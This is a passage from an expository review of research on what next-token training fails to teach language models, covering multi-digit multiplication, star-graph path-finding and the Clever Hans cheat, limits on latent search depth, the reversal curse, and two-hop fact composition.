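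Two layers are therefore enough for four-digit multiplication, so the limited depth of a forward pass can't explain why standard training failed. The two networks had the same design and ended up with the same task, but their training up to that point differed.

To see where standard training got stuck, Bai and colleagues tracked the loss, a measure of prediction error, for each output digit separately. The network quickly learned the last two digits and the first, and later the third from the right. The loss on the other four digits levelled off and never fell further. By then these digits were the only remaining source of error, so all further training was directed at them. The researchers conclude that the network had reached a local optimum, a setting that small adjustments can't improve even though much better settings exist.

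The failed network lacked the running sum, sₖ + rₖ₋₁, which is 84 for the tens digit of 47 × 86. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's internal numbers, recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful network. The successful network's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the relevant ones. In the failed network, changing an input digit often had too little effect on the middle digits of the answer.

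If the missing running sum is the cause, then training the network to compute it should repair the failure. Bai and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

L = L(next token) + λ × L(running sum)

The new term, weighted by λ, is the squared error in predicting the running sum at each position. For 47 × 86, the extra targets would be 42, 84, 40 and 4. With this term, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps.

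This is strong evidence that the training target matters, because a network of the same design succeeded when it had to predict something else as well. The digit formula may explain why the standard target helps so little. Teacher forcing gives the network the correct earlier digits, but these don't reveal the carries, since a digit of 4 could come from a running sum of 14 or 84. A running sum of 83 instead of 84 also gives the wrong digit, so an almost correct sum does little to improve the prediction. This problem differs from supervision lost through teacher forcing, because the middle digits kept producing a training signal, but it didn't lead the network to a solution.

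The result doesn't show that next-token training can never produce multiplication. Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% after standard fine-tuning. Their own network was far smaller and learned from fewer than a hundred thousand examples.

Next-token training can also teach a model the procedure without teaching it to use it. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), some of the training texts showed the working of a multiplication, and the rest gave only the answer. When a tenth or a quarter of the texts included the working, the trained model scored about zero if it always chose its most probable token. Reinforcement learning raised this score to 100%. The initial score was probably low because the model skipped the working, as most of its texts did. When the researchers instead sampled from the model's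 probabilities, some of the trained models were right about as often as the working appeared in the data. Reinforcement learning rewarded these correct attempts, which made them the norm.

### Is the difficulty in the notation?

Bai and colleagues describe the problem as one of long-range dependencies: a middle digit of the product depends on input digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that multiplication has no such dependencies until the numbers are written in a line. Long multiplication is done in columns, where each step involves a few neighbouring digits.

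Wei built a network around this idea, using binary numbers. The input is a grid in which the cell in row i and column j holds aᵢ × bⱼ. At each step the values move one cell diagonally toward the first column, where they add up. Each cell of the first column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. Every cell uses information only from its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. By applying the rule repeatedly, the network multiplied correctly at every length Wei tested, up to 4,096 bits, or about 2,467 decimal digits.

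This result is impressive, but the experiment changed much more than the notation. The grid already contains every product of two digits, with the ones to be added on the same diagonal, whereas Bai's network had to discover which pairs to combine. Wei also trained the network on single steps starting from correct intermediate states, which supervised the working directly, much as in implicit chain of thought. The better layout was not enough for transformers. Given the same grid and training, they learned the single steps perfectly but failed on longer numbers, where they had to repeat the steps many times.

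Wei accepts this and argues that the layout and the network have to suit each other. Wei also accepts that transformers can fit multiplication at a fixed length, citing a study that raised accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% by combining techniques such as reversed answers, more layers and a progression from short problems to long ones. Wei's objection undermines the idea that multiplication is inherently difficult for neural networks. It leaves mostly intact Bai's diagnosis that the small transformer could have computed the answer but didn't learn to do so under standard training.

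### Arithmetic inside trained models

Large language models pick up arithmetic from general text, and their methods don't look much like the one taught in school. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that several models solve short problems with a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within some range, and their combined effect favours the right answer. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

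*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reviews work showing that language models represent numbers partly as waves. Slow waves track a number's approximate size, and fast ones track remainders, such as whether it is odd or even. Bai's successful network also separated odd digits from even ones. In its last layer, the ten digits formed the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other.

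The rough size and last digit of a sum are enough to add two-digit numbers. If the sum lies between 90 and 99 and ends in 5, it must be 95. But the rough size and last digit of a long product don't determine its middle digits, which models tend to get wrong.

Bolton and colleagues tested five small models on 16,991 products of up to three digits by four, without letting them write out steps, and examined their errors. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, answered 56.4% correctly, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, that digit still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected for a random wrong digit. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one, which suggests faulty carries.

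These errors seem to come from imprecise calculation rather than from guessing which digits usually go together. The Llama and Gemma models showed no sign of the odd-even pattern, however, perhaps because they got most of the problems wrong. A smaller Qwen model showed it more weakly while getting more answers right.

Memorisation also seems to matter less as models grow. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, compared the multiplication accuracy of seven Qwen2.5 models with how often the material appears in a large collection of web text. The correlation fell from 0.27 for the smallest model to 0.04 for the largest. The smallest model answered 2 for 1 × 1, while a much larger one answered 1006 instead of 986 for 34 × 29, which resembles a human carrying error. Some of the fall in correlation may be a side effect of higher accuracy, since the largest model got 98.6% of products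 up to 99 × 99 right, leaving few errors for frequency to explain.

### Multiplication without tools in 2026

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested thirteen recent models on four-digit products without written steps. Baseline accuracies ranged from 31.5% to 99.3%, though they caution against reading the figures as a ranking. Even the lowest is far above the accuracy of Bai's network with standard training.

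A model that usually multiplies accurately can still make unexpected errors. Sato tested GPT-5.2 on every pair of factors in order of size and had it reply with only the integer. The model made no errors up to 126 × 126, but then answered 10314 for 127 × 82. The correct product is 10414, so only the middle digit was wrong.

Writing out the steps helps a great deal but takes many tokens. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models without reasoning training did well on addition but very poorly on multiplication, while reasoning models improved by using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. Long calculations also create more opportunities for carry errors. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested frontier models on additions of up to 100 digits and found that carry errors and misaligned digits accounted for more than half of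 every model's mistakes. The only model that stayed accurate had access to code and usually wrote a short Python script.

The best models of 2026 can handle quite large products. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal online test updated in June 2026, gave models seven multiplications five times each, up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. The published summary doesn't give the models' reasoning settings or say whether they could run code, so the result isn't clear evidence about unaided multiplication. The comparison with May 2025, when no model solved the nine-digit problem, is also doubtful because JavaScript had rounded the 18-digit product in the answer key, and sanand0 did not rerun the older models after correcting it.

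An unfamiliar number base is a better test of whether models have learned the rule or just its usual form. The digit formula also works in base 7 if you replace 10 with 7, so 6 × 6 is written as 51, meaning five sevens and one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models addition and multiplication problems of up to ten digits in bases 10 and 7, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base 10 addition problem at least once. On average, the models left 40% of the base 7 multiplication problems unsolved, the worst result of the four combinations of base and operation.

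This resembles GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers, and it supports the view that practice on common forms explains part of the models' success. But people who multiply well in base 10 would struggle in base 7 too, and they would probably convert back and forth, which adds steps. Repeated attempts help show whether a model lacks the procedure or carries it out unreliably. On six-digit products in base 7, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters solved 14% of the problems on the first attempt but 84% within 32 attempts. It is very unlikely to have found so many long answers by luck, so it could evidently carry out the procedure but usually made an error somewhere. The smallest DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, never solved a base 7 product of seven or more digits.

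## Finding a path in a star-shaped graph

Bai's small network learned to multiply once it had to predict something besides the next digit, which suggests that the training target had caused the earlier failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a path-finding task that one simple method always solves, so that this kind of failure would be as plain as possible. Their experiment is the most direct evidence that next-token training can itself stop a model from learning an inference, although later studies have narrowed that conclusion considerably.

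### A route that is easy to find backwards

A star-shaped graph has a start point from which several arms of equal length extend. Here is one with two arms, in which each number is the label of a point, or node:

```
      3 → 9 → 4
    ↗
  7
    ↘
      1 → 5 → 8
```

The model doesn't see this drawing. It receives the links in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

> 5→8, 7→3, 9→4, 1→5, 3→9, 7→1. Start: 7. Goal: 8.

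The correct answer is 7, 1, 5, 8. The labels change from graph to graph, so memorising them is no use.

From node 7, the path to node 8 could go through 3 or 1, and the links leaving 7 don't show which arm leads to 8. Working backward from 8 requires no choices, because the only link into 8 comes from 5, and the only link into 5 comes from 1, which is next to the start. Reversing this route gives the answer: 7, 1, 5, 8. But the model has to write 1 before it writes 5 or 8, so it must complete the backward search inside the network before it writes its first choice.

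### The Clever Hans cheat

Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct beginning of the answer each time it predicts the next node. The example above therefore turns into three separate exercises:

1. After 7, predict 1.
2. After 7, 1, predict 5.
3. After 7, 1, 5, predict 8.

To predict 5, the model only has to find the link that begins with 1 and copy its other end. It can predict 8 the same way, from the link that begins with 5. In both cases, it can use the part of the answer it has already seen as a cue, without looking at the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

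Copying from a link is easy to learn. Once the network does it reliably, it predicts the later nodes almost perfectly, so those nodes have almost no further effect on its parameters. From then on, it can learn to search only from the choice between 3 and 1. In a graph with arms of 19 nodes, 18 of the 19 predictions train only copying. Bachmann and Nagarajan blame this loss of supervision for the failure.

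Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that one node per example isn't enough, even with plenty of examples, because the signal from that node is all or nothing. Suppose the search takes l steps, and for each step the network could use any operation from a set C. For example, one operation finds a given node in the list and outputs the entry just before it, and another outputs the entry three places before it. There are |C|ˡ possible combinations. With ten operations, that makes 10,000 for four steps and a billion for nine. If even one operation is wrong, the search ends up at an arbitrary node. A network with three of four operations right therefore predicts the first node no better than one with none right, so training has no partial success to build on. Their Proposition 3 states that under these conditions, learning takes time of order |C|ˡ or more.

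The proposition assumes that the operations have discrete outputs and that changing any one operation completely changes the tokens that still provide supervision. It also assumes that the arms aren't very short and that the model has no head start, such as earlier training on searches with the steps written out or a preference for repeating one operation. The exception for that preference is awkward because the search in a star graph does repeat a single operation, so a learner with the preference would have ten possibilities to try instead of 10,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge the exception and describe their overall case as conceptual and empirical, without a formal proof. The proposition gives a reason to expect real networks to have difficulty, but only experiments can show whether they do.

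### One in two, one in five, one in ten

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs of a given size and tested them on new graphs of the same size. The models were a small transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text; and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running memory. They trained each model until it got every training graph right, and continued for up to 500 passes through the data with the models that needed less compute, in case a general method emerged late.

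On new graphs, all three models did about as well as picking an arm at random. They scored 48% to 50% with two arms, 19% to 20% with five, and 8% to 10% with ten. With twenty arms, they couldn't fit the training graphs. Unlike BERT, which did well on logic puzzles generated the same way as its training puzzles, these models failed on new problems of the kind they had trained on. Mamba, which doesn't use attention, failed along with the transformers, so it is hard to attribute the failure to attention.

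To check for the cheat, the researchers picked an arm at random, gave the model that arm's first node, and let it continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the researchers supplied the correct first node, the small transformer completed even routes of about 40 nodes with few mistakes. Nearly all of the errors occur at the first choice, so compounding error can't explain the low scores.

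The researchers then tried two repairs. In one, the model wrote the route backwards, starting from the goal. In the other, they replaced the earlier answer tokens with a meaningless symbol during training, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, as percentages of routes that were entirely correct:

| Arms | Nodes per arm | Random choice of arm | Ordinary training | Route reversed | Earlier answer hidden |
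|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 19 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Reversing the route also worked for the other two models on graphs with up to ten arms. This repair keeps both next-token prediction and teacher forcing, so the failure comes from combining them with an answer whose hardest part comes first. Hiding the earlier part of the answer tests the cheat more directly, because the order of the answer stays the same. In a successful run on graphs with five arms, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it had found how to work backward from the goal without being shown. But models often failed to learn the task with the earlier part hidden. Mamba never learned it, and the small transformer learned it only on the smallest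 graphs.

In another test, GPT-2 Large had to output only the first node. It still did no better than guessing, even though it had nothing to copy. The cheat therefore seems to do harm by removing the supervision from the later nodes, not by diverting the network from a solution it would otherwise find. The first node alone doesn't provide enough supervision to learn the task.

### Easier examples also solve the problem

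Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduced the failure on graphs with as few as nine nodes, then showed that small changes to the training data make the task learnable with ordinary teacher forcing. In one version, the goal during training could be any node on an arm, not just the last. In the example above, the model finds the first node by going back one link if the goal is 5 and two links if it is 8. A network can learn the short search and extend it. It also worked to mix graphs with arms of different lengths, to train on certain branching trees and test on stars, or to blank out or replace some of the earlier answer tokens at random.

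When the goal or the arm length varies, the model can still copy each later node from the link before it. Frydenlund concludes that this cheat is not the only cause of the failure and that preventing it is unnecessary. Frydenlund's explanation is that the original training set lacked easier versions of the same search. This fits the argument behind Proposition 3 quite well, because easy examples reward a partly learned search and so remove the all-or-nothing signal. It is harder to reconcile with Bachmann and Nagarajan's broader claim that the failure calls next-token training into question. However, none of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the arms became longer and more numerous, and the largest graphs had only five arms.

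Two of Frydenlund's other experiments suggest that planning may not be the main difficulty. A transformer of this kind reads from left to right, so it can't use later links in the list when it processes an earlier one. When the links of each arm appeared in order, though still mixed with those of other arms, the models could learn the task. In the other experiment, models had to list each arm's first node with its last node before giving the route. Models learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They typically wrote the first node of an arm correctly and then failed to name its last, although following an arm involves no decision. They had trouble learning to follow several links in a row without writing anything down.

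Frydenlund's models learned from easier data. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) instead trained transformers on up to 50 million different graphs, 250 times as many as in the original experiment, and had them predict the list of links as well as the route. In most settings, the models then found more than 95% of the routes. Models trained on the same number of graphs to predict only the route didn't learn the task, so more data alone was not enough, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had argued. But the successful version is closer to ordinary practice, because developers normally train language models to predict whole documents. Trainin and colleagues don't know why predicting a list of random links helps so much.

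### How far a model can search without writing

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how long a search a model can learn to do inside the network. They had models output only the first node on the correct arm, which leaves nothing to copy. They defined the depth of a graph as the number of links from the start to the goal, so the example above has depth three. They left out depth two because the answer would be the node next to the goal.

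A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to find paths in graphs of depth three with up to five arms, but failed at depth four. Expanding it from 8 layers to 32 didn't help. Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest arms had depth four by this measure, which helps explain why they saw only failure. Much larger models did slightly better after fine-tuning. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters reached depth three, the 32-billion version reached four, and GPT-4o reached five. Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, but it reached seven with three solved examples in the prompt and its written reasoning turned off.

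The figure for GPT-5.4 needs some care. To compare graphs with different numbers of arms k, the researchers converted accuracy into a skill score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With five arms, for example, an accuracy of 60% gives a skill of 0.5. Xu and colleagues count a depth as reached if the skill is reliably above zero for at least one number of arms, so GPT-5.4 reaching depth seven means that it could still do better than chance there. Its average skill had already fallen to 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six. Xu and colleagues tested it on only 100 graphs of each kind.

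Some models could carry out longer searches than they could learn directly. Training on graphs of depth six, seven or eight never raised a model's accuracy above chance, but models trained on shallower graphs learned a method that still worked to some extent at depth eight. When Qwen 2.5-7B failed on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes further along the correct arm. It had apparently worked back from the goal and stopped too soon. So the limited depth of a forward pass restricts how far a search can go, but training becomes difficult at depths below that limit.

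Writing out the steps removed almost all of the difficulty. When Xu and colleagues trained the Qwen models to write the route from the goal back to the first node, the models learned within about 20 parameter updates and solved graphs of depth 20, the deepest tried. The tiny transformer also improved, though it still failed on some graphs with many arms. The researchers then gradually deleted the written steps from its training examples, the method that had worked for multiplication. Afterward it could find paths without written steps up to depth six, but only on graphs with two arms.

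Training on easy and hard problems together can let models search much further ahead without writing out the steps. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abulhair Saparov and others in which small transformers searched at least 15 steps ahead in a single forward pass, with nearly perfect accuracy. The study's training problems ranged from shallow to deep, whereas each model in *The Depth Ceiling* trained at a single depth. According to Frydenlund, Saparov's group used ordinary left-to-right models and more varied graphs rather than stars, and found that learning became harder as the graphs grew.

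The maximum depth a model learns also depends on the amount of training. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 graphs per setting and trained their tiny transformer on 100,000. Trainin and colleagues used millions of graphs and trained their transformers to predict the list of links as well. Those transformers learned routes of depth four even with five or ten arms. Limits of three or five are therefore best treated as results for particular training sets, and they may not hold for newer systems, since none of these experiments included a model with recurrent depth such as Astra.

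### Training on more than the next token

Hiding the earlier answer worked on some graphs because it forced the model to predict several nodes ahead. Multi-token prediction has a similar effect without hiding anything. Extra output layers predict the tokens two, three or more places ahead from the same point in the text. In the example, the model must predict both 1 and 5 after reading only 7, so it can't copy 5 from the link that begins with 1. After training, the model generates one token at a time as usual.

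Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models on 500,000 star graphs with two arms. Accuracy stayed at 50% with ordinary next-token training but rose to 100% when models were trained to predict one extra token. They also built a tree-shaped task in which the route branches at every node, so copying never works. On this task, ordinary training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, so its advantage can't come only from preventing copying.

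Huang and colleagues explain the benefit of the extra output by how the layers learn. In a simplified transformer with two layers, the extra output trains the first layer directly, and that layer learns to locate the goal. The second layer can then learn to find the node before the goal. With ordinary training, the first layer gets its signal only through an untrained second layer, and they prove that this signal initially pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal. The proof covers graphs with two arms and a single node between start and goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary models to learn graphs that small easily, so the proof is more useful for explaining why the extra output helps than for showing that full-sized transformers must fail without it.

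Multi-token prediction also helped on problems less artificial than star graphs, though the gains varied widely. On 3-SAT, a harder relative of the 2-SAT problems described earlier, Huang and colleagues raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% by predicting seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, the same change raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

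*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a different training target. At each point in the text, a small extra network predicts the model's next internal state from its current state and the next token. The later state contains information about what follows, so training to make it predictable leads earlier states to contain that information too. The extra network is needed only during training.

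Teoh and colleagues tested this method on three graph sizes, the largest with seven arms of six nodes. With the original 200,000 graphs, it solved close to 100% of the problems at each size, while multi-token prediction did not solve all three sizes. However, the researchers set the number of steps predicted ahead so that the goal was always within range, which requires knowing the arm length in advance. On Countdown, their method raised accuracy from 33.1% to 54.8% by predicting one state ahead, while multi-token prediction with one extra token reached 39.2%. With eight steps, the two methods were nearly equal, at 58.7% and 57.3%.

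A discrete diffusion model begins with a blank answer and can fill in the positions in any order, instead of writing from left to right. Trainin and colleagues found that diffusion models needed far fewer examples than next-token models to learn star graphs, and that the gap widened as the graphs grew. The diffusion models filled in the end of the route first and worked backwards one link at a time. When they had to output only the first node, they needed about as many examples as the next-token models. Trainin and colleagues therefore say that the diffusion models had found an efficient shortcut and had not learned to look ahead. The shortcut also becomes less accurate when the model fills in several positions at once. On a graph with two long arms, filling in four at once reduced the share of correct nodes from nearly 100% to 76%, and filling in eight reduced it to 36%.

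### From star graphs to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose the same problem as star graphs. Suppose a hero's friend betrays him, and several pages later the friend turns out to have been a double agent. The writer had to invent the double agent before writing the betrayal. A model in training sees the betrayal first and can use it to predict the explanation, just as it uses 1 to predict 5. They conjecture that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then contrived explanations for them. They did not test this, and say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text.

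Frydenlund considers the conjecture unfounded, or at least extremely limited, because such small changes make the star task learnable. The star task differs from ordinary text because its nodes have no meaning and its training examples are all equally hard. Words in a story carry hints about what is coming, and a large collection of text contains plots and arguments of every length, including many with a single step between setup and payoff. Similar variety helped Frydenlund's models. This argument seems strong against the claim that next-token training can't teach planning at all, but weaker for long plans, since variety didn't help much on larger graphs.

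Tests on ordinary language give the conjecture little support so far. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on standard benchmarks from 58.8% to 59.2%, and multi-token prediction didn't raise it. Both methods made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token of the web pages. If lost supervision were a serious problem in ordinary text, a method that nearly eliminates it on star graphs should have helped more. But on most of these benchmarks the model chooses between short answers, which hardly tests planning. On simple children's stories, the internal states of models trained with next-latent prediction contained more information about words up to 20 tokens ahead.

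The same researchers also trained models on millions of simulated taxi journeys through Manhattan, a task that resembles the star graph but has much more varied routes. After ordinary training, a model produced valid routes between new pairs of places 97% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly forced it to take detours, 85% of its routes were valid, compared with 95% for a model trained with next-latent prediction. So ordinary training taught the model a good deal about the streets, but its knowledge was less reliable away from the routes it would have chosen itself.

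Large commercial models provide some evidence that ordinary training also teaches search. The researchers gave them no examples and no training on star graphs, yet GPT-4o did better than chance at depth four and GPT-5.4 at depth five. The developers keep their training data secret, and it may have included similar puzzles, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that training on text produces only copying. Because these searches are so shallow, Xu and colleagues conclude that if the same limits apply to other kinds of reasoning, models will have to write down any long plan, and people will be able to read it. They caution that real problems such as proving theorems or writing code may contain hints that let a model plan further ahead without writing out its steps than it can on a star graph.

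## Reversing a learned fact and joining two facts

In the path-finding task, the prompt contains every link. Many questions people ask a language model depend on facts from its training, which it has to recover from its parameters. Models can then fail at inferences that seem simple. A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother may be unable to name him when asked who her son is. It may also correctly answer who sang a song and whom that singer married, but fail to name the spouse of the song's singer unless it first writes down the singer's name.

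### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities. Some statements gave the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and others gave the description first. Each kind covered 30 facts, with 30 wordings per fact. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that such facts can be reversed. The researchers then tested the model in both directions on the facts it had seen in only one order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest GPT-3 model.

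| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

Given a description, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set, so it hadn't even partly learned the reverse direction. Smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better, and training on 40,000 documents didn't help.

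To test whether the same pattern holds for real facts, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked for the child in each pair, it gave the right name at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of them. The real gap is wider, because the child questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the other direction. This experiment is less controlled than the first, because OpenAI's training data is secret and GPT-4 may have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without that kind of training also named parents much more reliably than children.

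Language models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. After three worked examples, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters reversed at least 96% of the statements it was given, and the larger versions reversed all of them. So GPT-3 could carry out the inference, but not on facts stored in its parameters.

### Why the loss ignores the reverse direction

Let A be Daphne and B her film. Leaving out the words in between, training on "A is B" raises this sum:

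log P(A) + log P(B | A)

The reversed question depends on P(A | B), the probability of Daphne after a mention of the film, and that term isn't in the sum. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic". The update may add information about the film to the network's representation of Daphne, but training doesn't reward adding information about Daphne to its representation of the film.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, point out that the chain rule connects the two directions:

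P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

Suppose one text in a thousand is about Daphne, half of those mention the film, and one text in two thousand mentions the film. Then every text that mentions the film must be about Daphne. A system that stored the probabilities and did the division could work out the reverse direction without learning it separately. A transformer computes P(A | B) in a separate forward pass that starts from B, and ordinary training doesn't force the result to satisfy the equation. Kitouni and colleagues call it the factorization curse when a model learns a distribution in one order of prediction and fails in another. A text of n tokens has n! possible orders, and next-token training uses one of them.

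The reversal curse is a failure even by the standard of predicting text. Berglund and colleagues accept that models predict what people write and not what is true, and a collection of texts can contain "A is B" without ever containing "B is A". But people often state a fact in both orders, so seeing one order should make the other more probable, and GPT-3 missed that regularity.

### Predicting in every order

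Kitouni and colleagues' remedy is to hide a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and train the model to predict the hidden ones from the rest. Sometimes the film is visible and Daphne is hidden, so the model gets practice at P(A | B). BERT's training also hides tokens, but always about the same share, so a long name rarely disappears completely and "Daphne" gives away "Barrington". These are the percentages of correct answers for the new method and for next-token training:

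| Task | Next-token, forward | Next-token, backward | Random share hidden, forward | Random share hidden, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up keys and values | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Birth dates of 10,000 invented people | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Facts from Wikipedia | 14 | 4.3 | 11 | 7.9 |

The method also solved a small star graph. On Wikipedia text, however, backward performance improved only slightly, and forward performance got worse. The new objective is harder to learn because the model has to predict from every possible combination of visible tokens. With the invented people, backward accuracy kept rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

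A seemingly simpler fix is to train a next-token model on reversed copies of each text. When the researchers reversed the text token by token, backward accuracy stayed at zero on both artificial tasks, because this scrambles the names too. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept names intact while reversing the rest, and their models did far better on reversed questions. Reversal can also lead a model to false conclusions, since "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. In a test by Kitouni and colleagues, a model trained on texts with the names swapped made this kind of mistake 44% of the time. It stopped making the mistake when they put markers around the reversed text.

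None of these methods necessarily teaches a model that a fact and its reverse are the same fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models with two hiding methods, then repeated the training without hiding the entity that the reversed question asks for. On the invented celebrities, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 0%. Even in the models that had learned to reverse facts, the internal state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. The models seem to have stored each fact and its reverse separately, although a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection.

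Kitouni and colleagues' description of the curse as "an inherent failure of the next-token prediction objective" now looks too strong. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept ordinary next-token training but added sentences with no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A model with a billion parameters then answered about half of the reversed questions, compared with almost none before, even though its training never required it to predict Alice from her husband Bob.

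Ma and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a one-layer transformer, whose weights they treat as a table linking inputs to outputs. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" and similar facts leaves the reverse entries equal, so given Bob, the model rates every possible wife as equally likely. With the extra sentences, gradient descent settles on a different table, in which the correct wife has the highest entry. The proof assumes that the network already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". This is a large assumption, but a model trained on a lot of text might well satisfy it approximately.

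### Two facts from separate documents

Real facts are a poor test of whether models can join two facts, because the answer may already be in the training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, therefore invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and put the two facts of each pair in separate documents. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these documents. For 450 pairs, the training also included a question joining the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. They tested the models on the same kind of question for the other 243 pairs.

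The models recalled the single facts, and they did well on the joined questions when they wrote down the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For the two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, the correct city was about as improbable as a city from another question.

The failure may come from the order in which the layers store the facts. Within one forward pass, the network must look up Russ's wife in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If training scattered facts at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be near 50% rather than near chance. Balesni and colleagues still tested the idea by training the first facts only into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts only into higher ones. Accuracy stayed near chance. Rewarding the network for representing "Hay" partway through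 didn't help either.

Accuracy did rise above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document, and when both appeared in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs. The first result is weak evidence of inference, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing lets a model associate the two directly. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation.

Balesni and colleagues' best evidence that models can join facts comes from pairing invented facts with real ones. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the language's creator. It could not have seen the answers to such questions in any text, because they depend on invented facts. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the joined questions correctly. If it had always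 joined the facts it could recall, it would have scored about 65%, so it managed the step perhaps a third of the time. This success surprised the researchers, who did not explain it.

### What very long training adds

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the negative result. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts and about 270,000 joined ones, such as "Barack's wife is born in 1964". After 14,000 updates, the model had fitted the training data but got at most 9.2% of new combinations right. When they kept training for about 50 times as long, it got almost all of them right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

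The improvement didn't extend to the 5% of facts that appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a joined fact. Accuracy on combinations of these facts stayed at zero even after two million updates. Balesni's test also used facts that had appeared only on their own, so the two studies agree on this case.

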